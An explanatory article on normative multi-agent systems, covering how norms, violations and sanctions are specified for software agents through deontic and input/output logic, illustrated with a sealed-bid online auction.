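# Normative multi-agent systems: norms, sanctions, illegal goals and illegitimate actions

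## Agents, norms and normative multi-agent systems

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous agents, many of them computer programs, that are subject to explicit norms and can break them. The research field of the same name, often shortened to NorMAS, grew out of research on software agents and the study of rule systems in law, philosophy, sociology and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, say the field deals with representing and implementing norms, managing violations, and enabling programs to reason about norms. They add that the norms need not be moral ones. A rule that bidding closes at noon counts as a norm, just as a rule against fraud does.

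### Agents and the BDI model

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Under the widely used "weak notion" of agency from *Intelligent agents*, such a program has four properties. It has some control over its own actions and internal state (autonomy), communicates with other agents (social ability), perceives its environment and responds in good time (reactivity), and takes the initiative (pro-activeness). Several agents pursuing their goals in a shared environment make up a multi-agent system. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also counts people among the agents.

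Many designers have built agents around beliefs, desires and intentions. These are known as BDI agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world. Desires are states of affairs it would like to bring about. They are its possible goals, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has committed itself to achieving, and it adopts plans, or sequences of steps, to achieve them. For example, an agent that buys stock for a hardware shop might believe that the shop has four drills left and that an auction opens on Tuesday. It desires both full shelves and low spending. Once it commits to buying drills on Tuesday, it has an intention, and it adopts a plan to register, estimate what the drills are worth, and bid. Rao and Georgeff (1995), who aimed to connect the theory and practice of BDI agents, described an air-traffic management system of this type that was then being tested at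 Sydney airport.

This scheme does not represent what others expect of the agent. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) observe in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that BDI models do not themselves include social attitudes, so a designer who wants the agent to take account of norms has to extend the model. The problem is different for newer agents that run on large language models. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that the classic agent works from explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, whereas the language-model agent's behaviour comes from what the model absorbed in training and is shaped by prompts, memory and tools. A programmer can inspect a BDI agent's intentions directly, but a language model contains no explicit list of them.

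### The auction

Suppose a wholesaler sells surplus stock through an online auction house. Each retailer sends a buying agent, and the agents come from different software firms. For each lot, an agent submits a bid that is supposed to stay secret until the auction house's software opens all the bids at closing time. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Every agent has the same permitted aim of getting stock for its own retailer as cheaply as it can.

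The auction house publishes a short rulebook containing the three basic kinds of norm. An obligation requires an action, as in the rule that the winner must pay within two days. A prohibition forbids an action, as in the rules against fixing prices with rivals and reading a rival's sealed bid. A permission allows an action, as in the rule that an agent may withdraw its bid before closing time.

Two violations of this rulebook matter most. Some buying agents may have the illegal goal of fixing prices with their rivals. Another agent may want only cheap stock but commit an illegitimate action by reading a rival's sealed bid to get it.

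### Why designers of open systems turned to norms

The auction is an open system, meaning that its agents come from different parties and may join or leave at will. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) list the conditions that the operator of such a system must accept. The agents decide for themselves whether to observe a norm, and the operator cannot control their reasoning. Some may be malicious or incompetent. They act for different principals, the people or firms they represent, whose goals may conflict. Ordinary commerce had similar problems long before software, since nobody can prevent a buyer from refusing to pay for goods already ordered. The parties can sign a contract or accept the rules of a marketplace, and rely on a third party to back those rules when the stakes are high. Because an agent only represents its principal, the principal bears the consequences,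 so the retailer is responsible if its buying agent breaks the auction's rules.

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, take from Verhagen's earlier work three possible ways to keep the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy. The most obvious is central control, which they judge to be a grave threat to autonomy. In the auction, it would mean that the auction house chose every agent's bid. The second is to build control into the agents, as with social laws that a designer works out in advance. That may suit a fleet of warehouse robots with a single owner, but the auction house did not write the buying agents and cannot make the firms that wrote them build anything in. The third is structural coordination, in which they include the learning of norms.

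Making breaches impossible works fairly well for some prohibitions. Andrighetto and colleagues mention a railway platform behind a fence, with a gate that opens only to a valid ticket. Obligations are harder to guarantee, because an agent would have to be forced to act, and an autonomous agent takes its own decisions. The usual course is therefore to offer an incentive for acting or a deterrent against not acting. Prevention is also limited to what the operator's computers control. As Noriega and colleagues point out, a bank's software can ensure that no account is ever overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, the auction house can encrypt the bids on its own server but cannot block a conversation between two buying agents on other people's machines.

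Better engineering would not remove a further difficulty. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, a set of constraints can exactly cover every desirable and undesirable situation only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere the designer will have failed to foresee something, and they conclude that an agent sometimes acts rationally and responsibly by disobeying. Even if one does not go that far, there is a practical problem, because an agent that physically cannot break rules has to comply with bad ones too.

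### Hard and soft constraints

The argument that did most to shape the field is about how designers specify computer systems. In the preface to a 1993 volume, which Boella and colleagues quote at length, Meyer and Wieringa complained that designers had ignored the distinction between behaviour as it should be and behaviour as it is. A typical specification ruled out illegal behaviour, so it gave no guidance on what should happen when somebody behaved illegally anyway, which is when guidance is needed. A useful specification has to be able to describe behaviour as illegal but possible.

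*The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, uses databases to illustrate the difference between hard and soft constraints. The world cannot violate a hard constraint, such as the fact that a person's age never decreases. If the database shows somebody growing younger, the database is wrong, and the software should reject the entry. The rule that borrowers return library books within three weeks is a soft constraint, because the library has no control over borrowers and books do come back late. If the software rejected lateness as a data error, its records would be false exactly when the librarian most needed them. The system therefore has to record that the book is late and mark this as a violation. The mark can then trigger a further consequence, such as the obligation to pay a two-dollar fine in their example.

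The same reasoning applies to a winning bidder who does not pay. If the auction software assumes that winners always pay, the lot stays reserved for that bidder, and the software has no instructions for what to do next. If payment is a soft constraint, the software can record the default, offer the lot to the second-highest bidder and charge the defaulter a penalty. The auction house can still punish default as harshly as it likes, as long as it has specified that default can occur.

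A norm is a soft constraint, though the boundary between soft and hard constraints is less clear in practice than in textbook cases. The standard example contrasts a train that passengers can board without a ticket, at the risk of an inspection and a fine, with a metro station that nobody can enter without a ticket. Andrighetto and colleagues reply that people do get past metro barriers, so even these prevent only most violations. They think it makes little sense to speak of a norm where no violation is conceivable. Noriega and colleagues likewise compare a rule that agents cannot break to a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Usage has not been uniform, however. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) reviews a tool for building agent institutions in which agents cannot violate the norms.

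Soft constraints have their own problems. The agents that monitor for violations are fallible and may miss too many, and offenders may find a way to block the sanction. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* reports a consensus that, in open systems, an agent may also break a norm because it is better off accepting the sanction. For example, a retailer that earns more interest by paying late than it loses to the fine will pay late every time, so the auction house needs to take that interest into account when it sets the fine.

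Permissions cannot be treated as constraints, hard or soft. An obligation or a prohibition marks some behaviour as a violation, whereas the permission to withdraw a bid rules nothing out, and an agent that never withdraws one has done nothing wrong. Boella and colleagues object to treating norms as application-specific constraints for this reason, using the example of permission to use a resource under an access-control system. This is one of their reasons for wanting a general theory of norms, for instance in deontic logic.

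### Habits, conventions and built-in laws

Norms regulate dealings between an individual and others, so for Andrighetto and colleagues, a pattern that one agent falls into by adapting to its surroundings is a habit rather than a norm. For example, a buying agent that always bids in the last minute because its own records show that late bids do well is following a habit, and no other party has grounds for complaint if it bids earlier next week.

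A convention is a standard that a group generally accepts. It is often unwritten, and breaking it brings little or no punishment. A behaviour is not a convention just because everybody does it; everybody sleeps, for example. Driving on the left in Britain began as a convention and later became law, meaning that an authority wrote it down, published it and enforced it through courts. The buying agents might likewise develop a convention of bidding in round numbers without anyone telling them to.

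Some researchers also count unwritten regularities in agents' behaviour as norms. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, contrast a legalistic view with an interactionist one. On the legalistic view, norms come from above and sanctions keep agents to them. On the interactionist view, norms can be regularities that emerge among the agents without an enforcement system, and blame and exclusion by other agents are often enough to maintain them. The disagreement is partly about the word "norm", but it also matters in practice. An agent that has just joined an auction can look up an explicit rule before its first bid, but it can learn an unwritten one only by watching the other agents or offending them.

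Built-in social laws raise the opposite difficulty, because they are deliberate but leave the agent no choice. In 2008 Boella and colleagues described five levels in the development of normative multi-agent systems. At the lowest level, a designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically. Systems at the second level represent norms explicitly, and at the third level agents can add and remove norms by following the system's rules. A built-in law is therefore a primitive kind of norm on this scale, but under the definition that the same three researchers had given two years earlier, a system with only built-in laws would not count as a normative multi-agent system.

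### Three definitions of a normative multi-agent system

Jones and Carmo proposed the broadest of the definitions in 2001. They described a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms that prescribe how the agents ideally should and should not behave. The definition allows actual behaviour to deviate from this ideal, which is the essential point about violation. It leaves open whether anyone has written the norms down, who may change them, and what happens after a breach.

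Boella and colleagues objected in 2006 that the earlier definition was too general, because a normative system consists of norms and does not contain the agents. They also objected that it precludes the agents' control over the set of norms. The second objection looks too strong, at least against the passage they quote, which does not specify who controls the norms and so does not rule out control by the agents. They instead define a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system together with normative systems, such that the agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify "how and in which extent the agents can modify the ...".

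The 2006 definition adds two requirements, explicit norms and a rule about changing them. It deliberately omits the inner workings of the agents, so a BDI program and a language-model agent can both qualify. It also omits detection and punishment, though the surrounding text makes clear that systems were expected to have both. The phrase "explicitly represented" has needed interpretation since. On the strong reading that Andrighetto and colleagues discuss, both the agents and the system must contain the norms in declarative form (as statements, separate from the program's procedures). On the weak reading, the norms need only appear in the overall specification. The weak reading makes it easier to ask whether a finished system complies with a given set of norms, but it risks turning every design requirement into a norm.

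Participants in a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, agreed on the later definition in March 2007 after four days of discussion. It describes a multi-agent system organised by means of mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify and enforce norms, to deliberate about them, and to detect violation and fulfilment. In 2008, Boella and colleagues gave reasons for including several of these mechanisms. Agents that join an open system may not know its norms, so somebody has to communicate them. Where norms emerge among the agents, the system's infrastructure cannot do all the enforcement, so the agents need ways of detecting breaches themselves. The workshop participants' interests had moved in that direction. In a vote on future scenarios, more than half favoured social settings such as virtual communities, and fewer than a fifth chose electronic commerce with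 centralised solutions, the category that includes the sealed-bid auction.

The 2007 wording is no longer explicit that agents can choose to disobey, so readers have to infer this from the mention of deliberation and violations. It also omits the limit on how far agents may alter the norms. Because the list is so long, one may ask whether a system that lacks one item still counts as a normative multi-agent system.

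Whether the auction counts as a normative multi-agent system depends on the definition. Suppose that the auction house publishes its rulebook, fines offenders, and allows no agent to propose an amendment. Jones and Carmo's definition easily covers this case. The 2006 definition covers it too, if the extent to which agents can modify the norms may be zero. Under the 2007 definition it is a doubtful case, because the participants have no mechanism for creating or modifying norms, unless the auction house's own power to rewrite the rulebook is enough. Recent work draws on both of the later definitions. Slavkovik and colleagues assume, much as in 2006, autonomous agents of unknown internal design that can intentionally violate a norm. They also assume an institution, made up of special agents or frameworks, that monitors, enforces and maintains the norms. In the auction, this institution is the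 auction house and its software.

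## How a norm is written for an artificial agent

A machine-readable norm has more parts than the same norm in English because software cannot fill in what a sentence leaves out the way a human reader can. If the winner of an auction must pay within two days, the auction house also has to specify when the two days begin, which payment settles which lot, and what happens if no money arrives.

### The parts of a norm

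Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, writes a norm as a list of seven items. Applied to the payment rule, with a fine of €50 for default, the list looks like this:

| Part | Payment norm |
|---|---|
| Modality (obligation, prohibition or permission) | obligation |
| Regulated content | pay price P for lot L |
| Role of the agents it binds | winner |
| Activation condition | the software opens the bids for lot L at time T, and the winning price is P |
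| Expiry condition | the clock reaches T + 48 hours |
| Sanction | fine of €50 |
| Reward | none |

With O for obligation, the norm is written ⟨O, pay(L, P), winner, won(L, P, T), clock(T + 48h), fine(50), –⟩. L, P and T are blanks for a lot, a price and a time. Criado Pacheco requires every blank to appear in the activation condition, so that the software can fill in the rest of the norm as soon as that condition holds. If the designer left T out of the activation condition, the expiry condition would have no date.

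The norm binds a role because the auction house does not know in advance which agents will turn up. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) divides a norm into almost the same seven parts. In both schemes, a norm can regulate either an action or a state of the world.

A prohibition fits the same template. The ban on reading a rival's sealed bid binds every bidder, becomes active when the rival submits the bid, and expires when the auction house opens the bid, after which anybody may read it.

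The payment norm requires nothing of anyone until an agent wins a lot. When an agent wins lot 7 for €300 at noon on Tuesday, the software creates an instance of the norm with the agent's name and the other blanks filled in. An agent that wins three lots has three instances. In Criado Pacheco's scheme, an instance remains active until its expiry condition holds, even if the activation condition no longer does. The payment norm depends on this because the obligation has to outlast the opening of the bids, which is over in a moment. Other norms should last only as long as their cause. Criado Pacheco's example obliges drivers to slow down in an area of heavy rain, and its expiry condition is that the heavy rain has stopped.

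Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, object to formats in which only the clock can activate a norm. Such a format can express a ban on parking between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., but not a ban that runs from the start of rain until 15 minutes after it ends, which an agent has to apply by observing the weather. They also give each norm an identifier, so that a notice of violation can name the rule the agent broke. The identifier also helps the system record when each norm took effect and when the institution repealed it, which it needs to know because an agent can violate only a norm that is in force at the time. Criado Pacheco's seven parts have no place for this information.

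### When a norm is active, fulfilled or violated

Under the usual test, an agent discharges an obligation with a deadline if it acts in time and violates it otherwise. Suppose the agent bidding for lot 7 either pays on Wednesday or does not pay until Friday.

| Time | Agent that pays on Wednesday | Agent that pays on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11:00, bidding open | no instance | no instance |
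| Tuesday 12:00, agent wins lot 7 | active | active |
| Wednesday 15:00 | pays €300: fulfilled | active |
| Thursday 12:00, deadline | fulfilled | violated, €50 fine due |
| Friday 09:00 | fulfilled | pays €300: still violated |

On Wednesday afternoon, the agent that will pay late has neither fulfilled nor violated its obligation, because the deadline has not passed. A monitor that checked only for "won and not paid" would fine every winner one minute after the auction closed, before payment was due.

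By contrast, an agent violates a prohibition, such as the ban on reading sealed bids, as soon as it does the forbidden act. It complies only if the ban expires before it has done so. The heavy-rain obligation works the same way, since a driver who speeds for one minute has already broken it. Criado Pacheco's expiry condition can therefore be either a deadline for doing something once or the end of a period during which the agent must keep doing it. The seven parts do not distinguish the two, so the designer has to add that information. Otherwise, a monitor might wait for the rain to stop before it reports a speeding driver.

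Akinkunmi and Babalola point out another problem. If the record includes only the duty to pay and the Thursday deadline, a payment the agent made last week for a different lot may wrongly discharge the new obligation. The payment norm avoids this by specifying the lot.

Friday is a harder case because the instance expired at noon on Thursday. Under the norm as written, the agent owes a fine but is no longer obliged to pay for the drills. The auction house needs another norm for winners who have missed the deadline. Logicians call such a norm a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has already failed in a duty. These obligations proved surprisingly difficult to fit into a formal system.

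### Standard deontic logic

Designers use logic to find out what a rulebook implies beyond its literal text, and whether its rules can all hold together. Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O(p) means that it ought to be the case that p. The operators for prohibition and permission follow from it:

- F(p), "p is forbidden", means O(¬p), where ¬ is "not".
- P(p), "p is permitted", means ¬O(¬p).

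Reading a sealed bid is forbidden if agents ought not to read it, and withdrawing a bid is permitted unless agents ought not to withdraw it. Under these definitions every act is either permitted or forbidden, so the logic has no third category for acts the rulebook doesn't cover.

*Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) sets out the axioms, two of which matter here. Axiom K states that if p implies q ought to be true, and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true. Axiom D states that if p is obligatory, then not-p is not obligatory. In the usual interpretation, O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal world, a world in which everything is as it should be. Under this interpretation, axiom K is little more than common sense, and axiom D assumes that at least one ideal world exists.

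In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that the logic cannot represent. It concerns a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help.

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help. | O(go) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(go → tell) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬go → O(¬tell) |
| He does not go. | ¬go |

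The four sentences are consistent in English but not in the logic. Axiom K turns O(go → tell) into O(go) → O(tell), and since O(go) holds, O(tell) follows. O(¬tell) also follows from ¬go → O(¬tell) and ¬go. So Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which contradicts axiom D.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why giving up axiom D does not help, even though people do sometimes face real dilemmas. The logic still produces a dilemma that the English sentences do not contain. Worse, O(tell) and O(¬tell) together imply that everything is obligatory and everything is forbidden.

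Another repair rewrites the second sentence as go → O(tell), so that both conditionals have the same form. This removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from the mere fact that Jones does not go, because in propositional logic any conditional with a false first half is true. For the same reason, it is also true that if Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down. The rewritten version also implies O(go ∧ ¬tell), where ∧ is "and", which means Jones ought to turn up unannounced. In the encyclopedia's example of this oddity, one ought to keep a promise and also apologise for breaking it.

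The auction has the same structure. A winner ought to pay on time. It ought to be that a winner who pays on time pays no late fee. A winner who does not pay on time ought to pay the fee. This winner has not paid on time. In standard deontic logic, these statements imply that the winner must pay the fee and must not pay it. Braga and colleagues find the same problem in the Contract Net, a standard protocol in which one agent announces a task, others bid, and the announcing agent awards the task to one of them. They add rules that all agents must bid, that an award must follow, and that there must be no award if the bidding did not take place as required. If even one agent refuses to bid, an award is both obligatory and forbidden.

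While every agent complies, the formulas are consistent and a program can reason with them safely. Once an agent defaults, the formulas become inconsistent and the program can derive any conclusion, including that the auction house must pay the defaulter. Braga and colleagues mention fault-tolerant systems as another case, since these need a corrective action after something goes wrong.

Philosophers have proposed many solutions. One is to attach times to obligations, which works well enough for the auction. Until noon on Thursday the winner ought to pay the price, and after that it ought to pay the fee. This does not help when both duties apply at the same time, as when a regulation forbids a holiday cottage to have a fence or a dog, but requires a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog anyway. Another proposal, by Carmo and Jones, separates ideal obligations from actual ones. The encyclopedia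 objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

A more successful approach builds the condition into the operator. O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p, and it is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, but he does not tell them in the best of the worlds where he stays at home. These claims are about different sets of worlds, so they do not contradict each other. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, regards such systems as particularly good at handling contrary-to-duty cases. They are weaker with exceptions, which come up again where norms conflict.

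### Input/output logic

Part of the difficulty may come from treating norms as formulas. "The lot is sold" is true or false, whereas "Pay within two days" is neither, although an agent can obey or break it. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, complain that philosophers widely accept this distinction but deontic logicians often ignore it. In their system, which dates from 2000, a norm is an ordered pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case under that condition. The pair has no truth value. A set of these pairs works rather like a lookup table that takes in facts and returns obligations.

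The simplest version has three steps. First, the program adds to the known facts everything that follows from them logically. It then collects the x of every pair whose condition is among the results. Finally, it adds everything that follows logically from the collected x's. In symbols, out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))), where A is the set of facts, N is the set of norms, and Cn gives the logical consequences of a set.

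For the auction, let "paid" mean that the winner pays by the deadline. Two pairs are enough to start with:

- the payment norm, (won, paid)
- the late-fee norm, (won ∧ ¬paid, fee)

If the only fact is that the agent has won, the payment norm applies and the late-fee norm does not. The output is "paid" and its logical consequences. It does not include "won", because nobody is obliged to win. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary implication. Writing norms as pairs keeps obligations separate from facts, whereas a program given "won" and "won → paid" would conclude "paid" as a fact. The auction house's books would then show €300 that had not arrived, contradicting the bank's report of no transfer.

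Now suppose the deadline has passed and the facts are "won" and "¬paid". The conditions of both norms hold, so the output contains "paid" and "fee". This output is useful as a record of violations, since an obligation in the output that conflicts with a fact in the input is a violation. But the agent can't use it as an instruction, because it is too late to pay by Thursday noon.

Makinson and van der Torre therefore added a constraint. The program looks for the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts, and temporarily ignores the other norms. Any subset that includes the payment norm has "paid" in its output, which contradicts "¬paid", so only the late-fee norm remains and the constrained output is "fee". Steen applies the same procedure to Jones. The norm that Jones ought to go drops out, both conditional norms stay, and the output is that he ought not to tell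 his neighbours he is coming.

The drawback is that the obligation Jones violated is missing from the output, though Steen notes that it is in principle still in force. Parent describes the general problem this creates for checking compliance. If an obligation disappears from the model once an agent has broken it, the model provides no basis for recording the breach. In the auction, the software could compute both results, using the full output to find violations and the constrained output to determine what the agent should do next.

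The logic has stronger versions, and the choice between them matters in practice. One version feeds obligations back in as if they were facts. Suppose the rulebook also contains the pair (paid, release), so that the auction house must release a lot once the winner has paid for it. Since the winner is obliged to pay, this version treats the payment as made and derives the obligation to release the lot as soon as an agent wins. This is a fair description of how a sale ought to go, but a warehouse that acted on it could release lots before they were paid for. Another version reasons by cases. If every bidder owes a handling charge whether it wins or loses, an agent that knows only that it has either won or lost should conclude that it owes the charge. The simplest version does not draw this conclusion, because neither "won" nor "lost" is among the agent's facts.

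The wording of the norms also affects constrained output, and Makinson and van der Torre are unsure whether this is a virtue or a vice. Suppose the auction house writes a single norm that agents must neither read sealed bids nor fix prices. If an agent reads a sealed bid, the norm's output contradicts the facts, so the program sets aside the whole norm, including the ban on price-fixing. If the auction house had written two norms, the ban on price-fixing would still apply. A program could split such norms automatically, but Makinson and van der Torre say that this "looks suspiciously like hacking", and they do not know whether it would work in more complex cases. In the meantime, an auction house that uses this logic should write each prohibition as a separate norm.

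Permission here can be negative or positive. An act is negatively permitted if the norms do not produce an obligation to refrain from it. It is positively permitted if the rulebook explicitly allows it, or if its permission follows from something the rulebook explicitly allows. Makinson and van der Torre call positive permission more elusive because it is hard to say what "follows" means. An agent in an auction with no rule about withdrawing bids would have only negative permission to withdraw one.

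Steen's program *rio* performs these calculations by turning them into a series of satisfiability problems, in which a solver looks for values that make a formula true. It produces a finite list from which all the current obligations follow. Many earlier methods could only check whether a given obligation followed, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation had to guess which obligations to check and could miss an important one. The calculations are hard in the worst case, and adding constraints makes them harder.

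### Constitutive norms

The examples so far have started from facts such as "won" and "paid", but the auction house's server has no direct access to these. It receives messages and bank notifications, and something has to connect them with the terms of the rulebook.

Constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C", make this connection. In *Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents*, Criado, Argente and colleagues call X a brute fact, which is about the physical world, and Y an institutional fact, which makes sense only within an institution. Their example is that raising an arm in an auction counts as bidding. The philosopher John Rawls introduced the idea, John Searle gave it its best-known form, and Jones and Sergot brought it into artificial intelligence. In the online auction, a message that names an amount and reaches the server before closing time counts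 as a bid, and a bank transfer marked with the lot number counts as payment for that lot.

An agent cannot violate a constitutive norm. If its message arrives a minute late, the message does not count as a bid, but the agent has broken no rule.

These norms keep prohibitions short. Criado and colleagues point out that looking at a book during an exam and looking at another player's cards can both count as cheating, so a single ban on cheating covers both. The auction house can likewise ban price-fixing once and list separately what counts as price-fixing, such as agreeing on a maximum bid or taking turns to win. It can add to the list later without changing the ban. Agents also benefit from knowing these definitions. An agent that does not want to bid needs to know to keep its arm down, and one that trades in several marketplaces needs to know what counts as a bid in each.

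"A violation has occurred" can itself be an institutional fact. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a programming language around this idea. In their example, being on a railway platform without a ticket counts as a violation, and a separate sanction rule attaches a €25 fine to it. Counts-as rules lead from brute facts to institutional ones, while sanction rules lead back to changes in the world. Adapted to the auction, the rules might read:

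```
won(X, L), deadline_passed(L), not paid(X, L) => viol_payment(X, L)
viol_payment(X, L) => fined(X, 50)
```

On Thursday at noon, the facts about lot 7 match the left-hand side of the counts-as rule, with X as the buying agent and L as lot 7. The program adds the institutional fact that X has committed a payment violation. This fact matches the sanction rule, so the program fines X €50. Applying the counts-as rule is a simple form of monitoring.

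Rules can also form chains. In Aştefănoaei and colleagues' example, speeding is a violation, and speeding and failing to pay the fine in time is a further violation. Chains can have unintended effects. A €50 fine might reduce an agent's deposit below the auction house's minimum, which might count as another violation. Because a sanction can trigger a counts-as rule, the basic execution step in their language does not guarantee that a sanction follows every violation.

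The program works only with institutional facts, so its verdict depends on how well the counts-as rules fit the case. It will fine a retailer that transfers €300 on Wednesday but forgets the lot number. The retailer has paid in the ordinary sense, but no rule counts its transfer as a payment for lot 7.

### Conflicts between norms

Suppose the auction house has a confidentiality norm that forbids bidders to reveal their bids before the opening, and an audit norm that requires a bidder under audit to show its bids to the auditor on request. An hour before the opening, an auditor asks to see the bid of an agent under audit. The agent breaks the confidentiality norm if it shows the bid and the audit norm if it refuses.

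Constrained input/output logic detects the problem but does not solve it, so the rulebook also needs some way to rank the norms. Without a ranking, the logic yields two largest consistent sets, each containing one of the norms. A cautious program keeps only what follows from both sets, which gives the agent no guidance about showing the bid. A bold program combines the two outputs and instructs the agent both to show the bid and not to show it.

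The most direct way to resolve a conflict between norms is to rank them in advance, for example by placing national law above house rules, so that the higher-ranked one applies. Braga and colleagues include such a ranking in their models, partly because an agent with several roles can easily have conflicting duties. Ranking gives clear answers, but somebody has to decide the order, and a large rulebook has many pairs of norms to rank.

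Specificity needs no separate ranking, because it compares the conditions of the norms themselves. The audit norm applies only to bidders under audit, whereas the confidentiality norm applies to all bidders, so the audit norm is the exception and takes precedence. Parent gives three criteria for one norm to override another. The two norms' requirements must be incompatible, given the relevant background facts. The overriding norm must have the narrower condition. It must also be possible to comply with the general norm in the situation that the narrower norm describes.

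This last condition separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. The late-fee norm has a narrower condition than the payment norm, and its requirement is incompatible with paying on time, since nobody can owe a late fee on a bill paid by the deadline. If the first two conditions were enough, the late-fee norm would override the payment norm, and a late payer would have violated nothing. But the late-fee norm applies only to winners who have missed the deadline, and they cannot also have met it, so the norm is not an exception and paying late is still a violation. A bidder under audit, by contrast, could still keep its bid secret, so the audit norm is an exception.

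Exceptions cause a problem for the logics that rank worlds from better to worse. If nobody reveals a bid in the best worlds, and bidders under audit reveal theirs in the best of the worlds with an audit, then the best worlds overall contain no audits. Agents therefore ought not to be under audit, which none of the auction house's rules implies. The philosopher John Horty raised this objection with an example about table manners, in which a ban on eating with one's fingers and an exception for asparagus together imply that nobody ought to be served asparagus. Parent solves this by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. An audit can then be unusual without being bad, and an agent that obeys the audit norm does not count as violating the confidentiality norm.

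The third common criterion, recency, comes from law and gives a later rule priority over an earlier one. It suits rulebooks that change often, as long as each norm includes the date it took effect.

Braga and colleagues observe that the usual test for a conflict between two norms, whether an agent can comply with both at once, does not detect conflicts that involve permissions. If one rule allows agents to withdraw bids at any time before closing and another forbids withdrawal in the last hour, an agent that never withdraws complies with both, yet the rules conflict over whether it may withdraw in the last hour.

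The criteria can also conflict. If the auction house reissued its confidentiality norm last month and the audit norm is three years old, the confidentiality norm would prevail as the newer one, but the audit norm would prevail as the more specific one. Lawyers have a maxim for this case too, that a later general law does not displace an earlier special one. A buying agent can apply it only if the auction house has included it in the rulebook.

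## Illegal goals and illegitimate actions

In the auction, fixing prices with rivals is an illegal goal, and reading a rival's sealed bid to get cheap stock is an illegitimate action. These labels are not standard. Researchers more often classify the norms themselves, as norms about states of the world and norms about actions. The labels extend that distinction to agents' goals and actions.

### Definitions

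A transition system is a model made up of states, actions and transitions. A state describes the facts that the model records at one moment. In the auction, these might include which bids the agents have submitted, whether the software has opened them, who owns each lot and at what price, and whether any bidders have agreed to fix prices. An action leads from one state to another, and each such step is a transition.

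The auction house adds two sets to this model. The set B contains the forbidden states, here every state in which some bidders have a price-fixing agreement. The set C contains the forbidden pairs of a state and an action. It pairs "read the rival's bid" with every state in which that bid is still sealed. C has to contain pairs rather than actions alone because reading the rival's bid is permitted after the bids are opened.

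A goal is a set of states, namely all those in which the agent would have what it wants. The definitions are then short:

- A goal G is illegal if it contains at least one state and G ⊆ B, so that every state in it is forbidden.
- An action a is illegitimate in state s if the pair (s, a) is in C.

The requirement that at least one state satisfy the goal excludes impossible goals, such as both owning and not owning lot 7. Without it, this goal would count as illegal merely because no state, permitted or not, satisfies it.

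A goal is illegal if and only if every state that satisfies it is forbidden. The goal of owning cheap drills is permitted because an agent can get them by bidding well, although the states in which it gets them through a price-fixing ring are forbidden. The goal of owning cheap drills through such a ring is illegal because all of its states are forbidden. Narrowing an illegal goal only removes forbidden states, so it never makes the goal legal, whereas broadening it may.

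The definitions also differ in that whether an action is illegitimate depends on the current state, while an illegal goal is illegal in every state as long as the norms stay the same. For example, the same action can be illegitimate at eleven o'clock and legitimate at noon.

### The four combinations

Goals and actions can go wrong separately, which gives four cases.

| | Only permitted actions | An illegitimate action |
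|---|---|---|
| Permitted goal: cheap drills | The agent estimates what lot 7 is worth and bids €300. | The agent reads a rival's sealed bid of €280 and bids €281. |
| Illegal goal: a price-fixing agreement | The agent exchanges ordinary messages with its rivals until they have agreed on a maximum bid. | The agent also reads its partners' sealed bids to check that they are keeping to the maximum. |

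The agent that bids €281 ends up owning the drills, having paid a price that an honest bidder might have reached by luck. An auditor who looked only at this final state would find nothing wrong, because the only violation was one step the agent took to get there.

By contrast, the rulebook lets agents exchange messages and bid as little as they like, and forbids only the resulting agreement. An auditor who checked each step against the list of forbidden actions would therefore find no violation. Whether an agent can reach a forbidden state through permitted actions alone depends on how the auction house connects its set of forbidden actions to its set of forbidden states, which the definitions leave open.

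The sociologist Robert Merton drew up a similar-looking scheme in the 1938 essay *Social Structure and Anomie*, separating the goals a culture approves, such as getting rich, from the means it approves for reaching them. Conformists accept both. Innovators accept the goal but use unapproved means, and ritualists keep to the approved means after giving up the goal. Retreatists abandon both, while rebels try to replace both with something else.

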